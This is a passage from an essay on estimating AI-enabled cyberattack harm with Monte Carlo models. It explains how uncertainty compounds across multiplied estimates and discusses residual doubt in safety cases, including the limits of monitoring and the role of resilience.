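Some researchers are trying to supply the missing probabilities. The cybersecurity models that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Each estimate is a range. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range of possible results.

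Uncertainty grows quickly in models that multiply several estimates together. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success could each be three times higher or lower, the true figure could be anywhere from less than $2 million to $1.35 billion. Those extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% range is still roughly $7 million to $340 million.

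A range that wide can still be useful. It might show that uncertainty about the number of attackers matters more than uncertainty about the damage, or that even the highest estimate is small compared with some other risk. But it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a system meets a limit of $100 million a year, which is the kind of use Murray and colleagues warn against.

The range these models produce also differs from confidence in a safety argument, because it reflects doubt about the inputs and assumes the model includes all the ways an attack could happen. If the model leaves out an important type of attack, the true damage could be far above the range, so a decision-maker must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

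Barrett and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a developer can't rule out that monitoring might take more than a day to detect a novel attack. To accept this as a residual doubt under Assurance 2.0, the developer must assess how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do. But the developer chose monitoring because nobody can foresee what novel attacks will look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. The developer would then need evidence about recovery, and could get some of it from exercises without predicting the attack.
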